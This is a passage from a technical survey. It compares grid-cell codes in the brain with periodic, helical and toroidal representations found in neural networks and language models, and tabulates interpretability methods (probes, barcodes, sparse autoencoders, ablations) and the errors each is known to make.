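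Later work suggests that a simple helix captures only part of such a code. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes removing an idealised helix, made of one wave and a straight axis, from a model's fifth layer. The removal had little effect on line breaking within the original range of widths, but errors increased as lines got longer. Over counts from 20 to 300, the helix explained only 18 percent of the variance.

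Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions without a dictionary of features and made little progress. They did not know to treat the count and the line width as separate variables, or to look for the width only at line breaks. Their first probes also assumed a straight axis. The dictionary helped, but the researchers understood what the features did only after testing them on text with controlled line widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication in openly available models, also found features with hill-shaped tuning to position. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting.

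### Path integration and arithmetic as one problem

Researchers at the Geometric Intelligence lab at UC Santa Barbara and their collaborators treat modular addition and path integration as versions of the same task. Both involve a group, a set of operations where any two combine into another in the set and each has an inverse, such as adding numbers modulo 113 or moving around a square grid whose opposite edges are joined.

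*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a network receives a sequence of operations and has to output their combined result. Modular addition is the case with two inputs, and path integration has a longer sequence of displacements. Each operation shifts a fixed pattern x, and the target is x shifted by the total displacement. The pattern plays much the same role as the place-cell shape in the theory of Sorscher and colleagues.

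Any group breaks down into basic components called irreducible representations. When the order of operations doesn't matter, as with displacements on a flat surface, these components are waves. Marchetti and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a two-layer network learns the components one at a time. For displacements, it first learns the strongest wave in x.

A two-layer network has to combine the whole sequence at once, so the number of hidden units it needs grows quickly with the sequence's length. For 113 numbers, the formula from Marchetti and colleagues gives 336 hidden units for two inputs and 315,392 for ten. A recurrent network can add one input at a time and reuse the same units, so it needs no more units for a longer sequence. In the solution they construct, units connect only to other units with the same component. Networks that they trained on displacements in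 two dimensions developed roughly this pattern. Their proof shows that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it.

*A group theoretic perspective on path integration* (Kunin, Kymn and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the previous study, reports a proof that recurrent networks learn these components one at a time. In its experiments, units abruptly specialised in single components and formed modules, and the phases of the units within each module were spread roughly evenly.

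These modules differ from the brain's because each unit is tuned to only one wave, which makes it a band cell rather than a hexagonal grid cell. The result therefore fits the trained networks of Chu and colleagues, in which band cells help integrate movements, better than it fits the brain's modules. It may explain why a network would develop groups of units with shifted copies of the same wave, but explaining the hexagonal patterns requires a further step.

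### How closely the codes match

The next table compares these codes with the grid code, which has several modules, each made up of shifted copies of a map that is periodic in two dimensions.

| Code | Periodicity | Several scales | Shifted copies | Dimensions | Use in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Yes, in most neurons | Five frequencies in the main network | Neurons share frequencies | One, circular | Ablations confirm it |
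| Number helix | Yes, plus a straight line | Periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Neurons share periods | One | Replacing activity confirms it |
| Weekday circle | One cycle | No | No, seven separate states | One, circular | Supplies the day, but addition happens elsewhere |
| Line position | One main peak per feature, with ripples | No separate modules | Features are shifted but widen | One | Replacing activity confirms it |
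| Group composition | Yes, stripes in two dimensions | One wave per module | Yes, with evenly spread phases | Two in the displacement task | The network's weights fit the theory |

The line-position code is most similar to the grid system in its task, since the model adds up steps of different lengths, but its features resemble place cells. The codes for arithmetic are more similar to the grid code in form, because they combine several short periods.

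A difference in precision may help explain this. A periodic code is most efficient when the range is large compared with the precision the task needs. Probes for the character count have a typical error of about 5 characters, and a line of 150 characters contains only 30 steps of that size, so long waves may be enough. Addition requires distinguishing every number from its neighbours, and short waves are better for that. In language models, decimal notation probably also contributes to the short periods, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers.

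## Which measurements carry over from brains to artificial networks

A grid score, a barcode and a linear probe can lead to different conclusions about the same network because they measure different properties of its activity. The grid score depends on which units the researcher plots, whereas the other two depend only on the joint activity. Neuroscientists usually plot single neurons because electrodes record single neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can read activity along any direction, so they need a reason to choose single units.

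### Rotating a grid module

Apart from a constant, every map in an ideal grid module is a weighted sum of six functions, the cosine and sine of three equally strong waves. Suppose g(x) lists the activity of all the units at position x, and a second network has the activity h(x) = R g(x), where R is a random rotation. Then

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ = ‖R(g(x) − g(x′))‖ = ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.

All distances are the same, so both networks have the same torus and barcode. A linear probe also decodes position equally well from both, because its weights can undo the rotation. But each unit in the second network is a new mixture of the six functions, in which the three waves usually differ in strength. The next table gives the grid scores of several mixtures, calculated with the standard ring on a floor without walls.

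| Share of the variance in each wave | Appearance of the map | Grid score |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | Hexagonal lattice | 1.3 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | Lattice stretched into streaks | 0.7 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | Almost stripes | 0.2 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | Stripes | −0.1 |

After a random rotation, half the units score below about 0.65. About a third exceed 0.8, the cutoff in the 11,000-network sweep, and about a fifth fall below 0.37, the cutoff Banino and colleagues used. If the network has several modules, the rotation also mixes waves of unrelated lengths, which makes the maps irregular. This explains why random sums of grid cells lost their lattices but kept their torus in the simulations by Kang and colleagues.

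Such a rotation can change the result when units cannot be negative. A rectifier sets negative values to zero in each unit separately, so its effect depends on the axes. Given the inputs 1 and −1, two rectified units have the activities 1 and 0. If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the inputs become 1.41 and 0, which the rectifier leaves unchanged. Turning the axes back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Axes that the architecture or training singles out in this way are called a privileged basis.

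A transformer's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the layers between the attention layers) have a privileged basis because each of their neurons applies a nonlinear function to its own input. The residual stream is the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to, always through weight matrices. The architecture gives it no privileged basis, because rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's output unchanged. A transformer could therefore have an exact grid code in its residual stream even if none of the stream's coordinates resembled a grid cell.

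### Whether single neurons in language models are readable

Even with a privileged basis, a network may use one neuron for several purposes. Many interpretability researchers have regarded most language-model neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. In 2026, several groups challenged this view.

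Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles." Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

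These shares depend on which weak activations the auditor counts and what the auditor treats as one job. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the Titanic, but more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the workings of top models.

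In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

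They also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, but that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A readable neuron may therefore not be one the model needs, and it may not be the best detector either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually recognised harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

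In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model relies on its strongest activations. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Short descriptions of the neurons were enough to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

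inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent between the smallest and largest models, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the sorting of tokens between experts. When a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective.

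Other work also favours reading MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition is likely in the residual stream, which needs the compression more, but would cause too much interference if it also occurred in the neurons.

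These findings are a good reason to plot tuning curves for MLP neurons, but they do not show how often such neurons encode a coordinate. Someone who examined a grid cell's strongest activations without knowing the animal's position would see a dozen seemingly unrelated moments and might call the cell polysemantic. In a smooth periodic code, moderate activations also carry information, which a description of the strongest ones can miss.

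### Finding a torus without tracking position

Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, showed that researchers can find the grid code's torus without recording an animal's position on a floor. They reanalysed recordings of mice running on a wheel with their heads held still. They first grouped the neurons by how their activity correlates at different time lags, which requires no rate maps. Cells in the same module keep fixed relationships with one another, so they end up in the same group. They then computed each group's barcode, coordinates and shuffled controls much as Gardner and colleagues had done.

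In one mouse, a group of 211 cells had a toroidal barcode both on the wheel and in an open box. Each cell was active in about the same patch of the torus in both settings. This match is stronger evidence than either barcode alone, because an accidental torus would be unlikely to keep the same arrangement of cells.

Running on a wheel changes only one external variable, but it can move the activity over the whole torus. If forward running advances the two phases at different rates, the path winds around the surface and gradually covers it. If the rates form a simple ratio, the path soon closes on itself, and the barcode may show a ring instead of a torus.

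Hermansen and colleagues also analysed Neuropixels recordings from mice running through a virtual corridor. In one session, three groups of 25, 49 and 65 neurons had toroidal barcodes. They found 17 more groups with similar properties in 118 other recordings. They accepted a group only if its cells' patches matched those expected on a hexagonal torus and fit a square torus less well.

The method doesn't require position data, but it still relies on assumptions. The researchers chose different clustering thresholds and numbers of principal components for different datasets, and discarded groups of fewer than 19 neurons as too small to interpret. A later open-source toolkit includes similar steps and a shuffle control, which should make analyses easier to compare.

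### Why the module has to be isolated

Hermansen and colleagues plotted the joint activity of 483 grid cells from one rat in Gardner and colleagues' recordings. Without grouping the cells, they could not recognise a shape. The activity of the largest group, which had 75 cells, formed three clear loops. One loop matched the rat's heading, and the other two matched the axes of the lattice, as expected for conjunctive cells.

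The shape of several modules' joint activity depends partly on the animal's behaviour. In a small room, the animal's position determines the phases of all its modules at once, so their joint activity can form a sheet shaped like the floor, with an edge and no loops. If three modules vary independently, they have six phases in total, and their joint activity fills a six-dimensional torus with 6 loops and 15 two-dimensional cavities. If it takes ten points to trace each loop, one module needs 10² = 100 points and three need 10⁶, or a million, far more than the 1,200 that Gardner and colleagues kept for each barcode.

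Language models make the problem worse, because one hidden state may contain information about topic, grammar, position in the text and much else. The grouping step also relies on single units. A rotation leaves the barcode unchanged, but it can spread each module over all the units, so that clustering the units no longer separates the modules. The method may therefore need a privileged basis in practice.

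Even a clear torus does not show how the network is wired. Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024), in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, simulated 100 grid cells that learn from spatial inputs and also excite one another. The barcode of a torus appeared in 82 of 100 simulations when these connections formed a ring, and in 76 of 100 when they formed a torus. The ring can produce a torus because the spatial inputs supply the structure it lacks.

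*Context Is King* (2026) applied barcodes to language models, using prompts that arranged arbitrary tokens in a cycle. The longest loop in the models' average activity for these tokens lasted 8 to 11 times as long as the longest loop in matched random points. In a control that arranged the tokens in a tree, the ratio was 2.0 in one model but 4.7 in another. Because each barcode was computed from only 7 to 12 points, the researchers relied mainly on other measures and treated the barcode result as confirmation.

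A barcode computed from averages also cannot show whether activity ever occurs between those averages. Seven points evenly spaced around a circle produce a long bar, indicating a loop, but Gupta and colleagues found that activity for the days of the week forms seven clusters with gaps between them.

### How sparse autoencoders split a curve

A sparse autoencoder's features can help isolate one variable, but its training favours features that each cover only part of a curve. Suppose the activity lies on a circle of radius 1, and the training penalty is the sum of the feature strengths, which cannot be negative. Four features at right angles can reconstruct every point exactly, with an average penalty of 1.27. Twelve evenly spaced features can do so with a lower average penalty, 1.02, because every point is close to one of them.

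*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) confirmed experimentally that autoencoders can slightly lower their loss by "tiling" a circle in this way. The extra features may displace rarer concepts from the dictionary.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curved shape:

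- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features spans the whole shape.
- **Shattering:** different features cover separate parts, and few are active together.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping features are active at each point, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the shape.

Autoencoders tested on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and tori, captured the shapes best when about four features were active at a time, and did worse with fewer or more. In Llama-3.1-8B, all five types of autoencoder tested diluted the shapes. The features had hill-shaped tuning curves, each covering part of a variable such as temperature or the year.

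Most of the dictionaries also had features for the year's last digit, each active once every ten years, and features for the decade. The last-digit features have periodic tuning at one scale, and the coarser decade features separate the repeats. A researcher who looked at only one last-digit feature would see a digit detector, and would have to compare several features to recognise a code for years.

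To find such groups without choosing a variable, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets. They recorded each feature as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 when inactive, and modelled the probability of a combination as

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ).

hᵢ accounts for how often each feature is active on its own, and Jᵢⱼ is the link that remains between two features after accounting for all the others. The link is positive between features that jointly span a shape, because they tend to be active together, and strongly negative between features that tile separate parts of it, because they tend to exclude one another. Both kinds of link indicate that the features belong together.

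In a comparison of only three features each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, these links and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the groups most clearly. The similarity of the features' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find circles, separated them less clearly. Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour, political bias and, unexpectedly, the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it an unreliable workaround, because features that respond to several variables make the links less clear.

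*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) shows that a few separate features can also produce an apparent curve just because their activations are correlated, even if their directions are unrelated. For example, days of the year may form a ring because features for neighbouring dates are often active together. Overlapping tuning curves could therefore come from either one continuous variable that the dictionary has split or several discrete features.

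Testing the states between known values can help determine whether a model uses them. Bhalla and colleagues moved activity in Llama-3.1-8B from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the output probabilities changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues, who found step-like changes in the same model, also measured how sensitive the output was to small disturbances. The output was as stable as with ordinary activity only in seven separate regions of the ring. This sensitivity measurement is better evidence than a smooth change in output, because some gradual change is expected between any two points.

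Standard ways of selecting features can also exclude periodic ones. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) computes a tuning curve for each feature and classifies the feature as selective if the curve's peak exceeds three times its mean, or monotonic if the curve mostly rises or mostly falls. A smooth, repeating wave between zero and its peak meets neither criterion, because its peak is only twice its mean and it falls about as much as it rises.

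### Measures from the hippocampus

Researchers have also applied measures developed for abstract variables in the brain. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) followed a study of the human hippocampus by Courellis and colleagues and tested whether language models separate a hidden rule from the items it applies to.

In Zeng and Wang's task, a model sees one of four made-up words and answers "left" or "right". Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words reverse without warning. A model that has only learned each word's answer separately must relearn all four, but one that infers the reversal can make one mistake and then answer correctly for words it has not yet seen under the new rule. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first such word was better than chance. Across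 the Llama and Qwen models they tested, 16.2 percent of sessions showed inference, and the rate was higher in people.

They measured the geometry of the hidden states in two main ways:

- **Cross-condition generalisation** fits a linear decoder for the current rule on two of the words and tests it on the other two. Chance is 0.5.
- **The parallelism score** compares the change in activity when the rule reverses for one word with the change for another. It is the average cosine of the angle between these changes, so 1 means that they all point the same way.

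Rotating the activity changes neither cross-condition generalisation nor the parallelism score, so neither measure needs a privileged basis. Cross-condition generalisation was 0.85 in sessions with inference and 0.75 in sessions without it, and the parallelism scores were 0.50 and 0.41 respectively. Decoding of the words was nearly perfect in both kinds of session. The difference in rule geometry was strongest in the higher layers. However, larger models showed inference more often and tended to have clearer geometry, so part of this difference may come from comparing different models.

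The models also differed from the hippocampus. Even in sessions without inference, a decoder could identify the current rule with about 90 percent accuracy before the next word appeared. Zeng and Wang suggest this is because the prompt contains the full history of trials.

Two training experiments tested whether the geometry matters. Further training on examples of the task raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1 percent and made the rule directions more parallel. Training only to make the directions for the rule, response and reward more parallel raised the share to 43.2 percent. This second kind of training improved accuracy on the first unseen word by 20.6 percentage points when applied to the higher layers and by 4.8 points when applied to the lower layers, though the smaller gain is uncertain.

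The second experiment is the better test because it doesn't train the model to predict the answers. But it still groups the hidden states by rule, response and reward, so the model may learn about these variables while the geometry changes. The results suggest that the geometry plays a role, but they don't isolate its effect.

These measures work well for variables encoded along straight axes but can miss a periodic code. In the earlier example of a wave 60 cm long, a 10 cm step changes the activity by (−0.5, 0.87) at one position and by (0.5, −0.87) half a wavelength away. These changes point in opposite directions, so their parallelism score is −1, even though the same matrix performs both steps exactly.

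### The methods compared

The next table lists the main methods from all the cases and the errors that experiments, simulations or simple examples have revealed. The last column indicates whether a method can show that the network uses the code.

| Method | What must be known beforehand | Null or control | Known false positives | Known false negatives | Shows use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves and grid scores | The variable and the units to plot | Equally smooth noise and a field shuffle | Smooth random maps with a few evenly spaced fields | Rotated axes, square or striped codes | No |
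| Regression on brain recordings | Matching maps from both systems | Random maps with similar smoothness and dimensionality | Varied maps from an unrelated network | An accurate module with few dimensions | No |
| Linear probes | The variable's value for each input | Random labels, simpler inputs and held-out regions | Information that the network never uses | Codes that a weighted sum cannot decode | No |
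| Barcodes | Which units or directions belong together | Independent time shifts or matched random points | Unconnected cells with a shared rhythm, averages around an empty ring | Mixed variables, too few units, incomplete sampling | No |
| Groups of autoencoder features | No variable, but a trained dictionary | Randomly grouped features | Separate features with correlated activity | A curve split among many features | No |
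| Cross-condition generalisation and parallelism | The task's variables and conditions | Shuffled condition labels | Differences between the models compared | Periodic codes | No, unless combined with an intervention |
| Ablation | The units or connections to remove | Random removals matched for activity and connection strength | Damage from unbalanced activity | Redundant copies of a code | Yes, but not how the network uses it |
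| Replacing activity | A direction and its predicted effect | Equally large changes in other directions | Effects of activity that never normally occurs | A direction that decodes well but that the network does not use | Yes, if the output changes as predicted |
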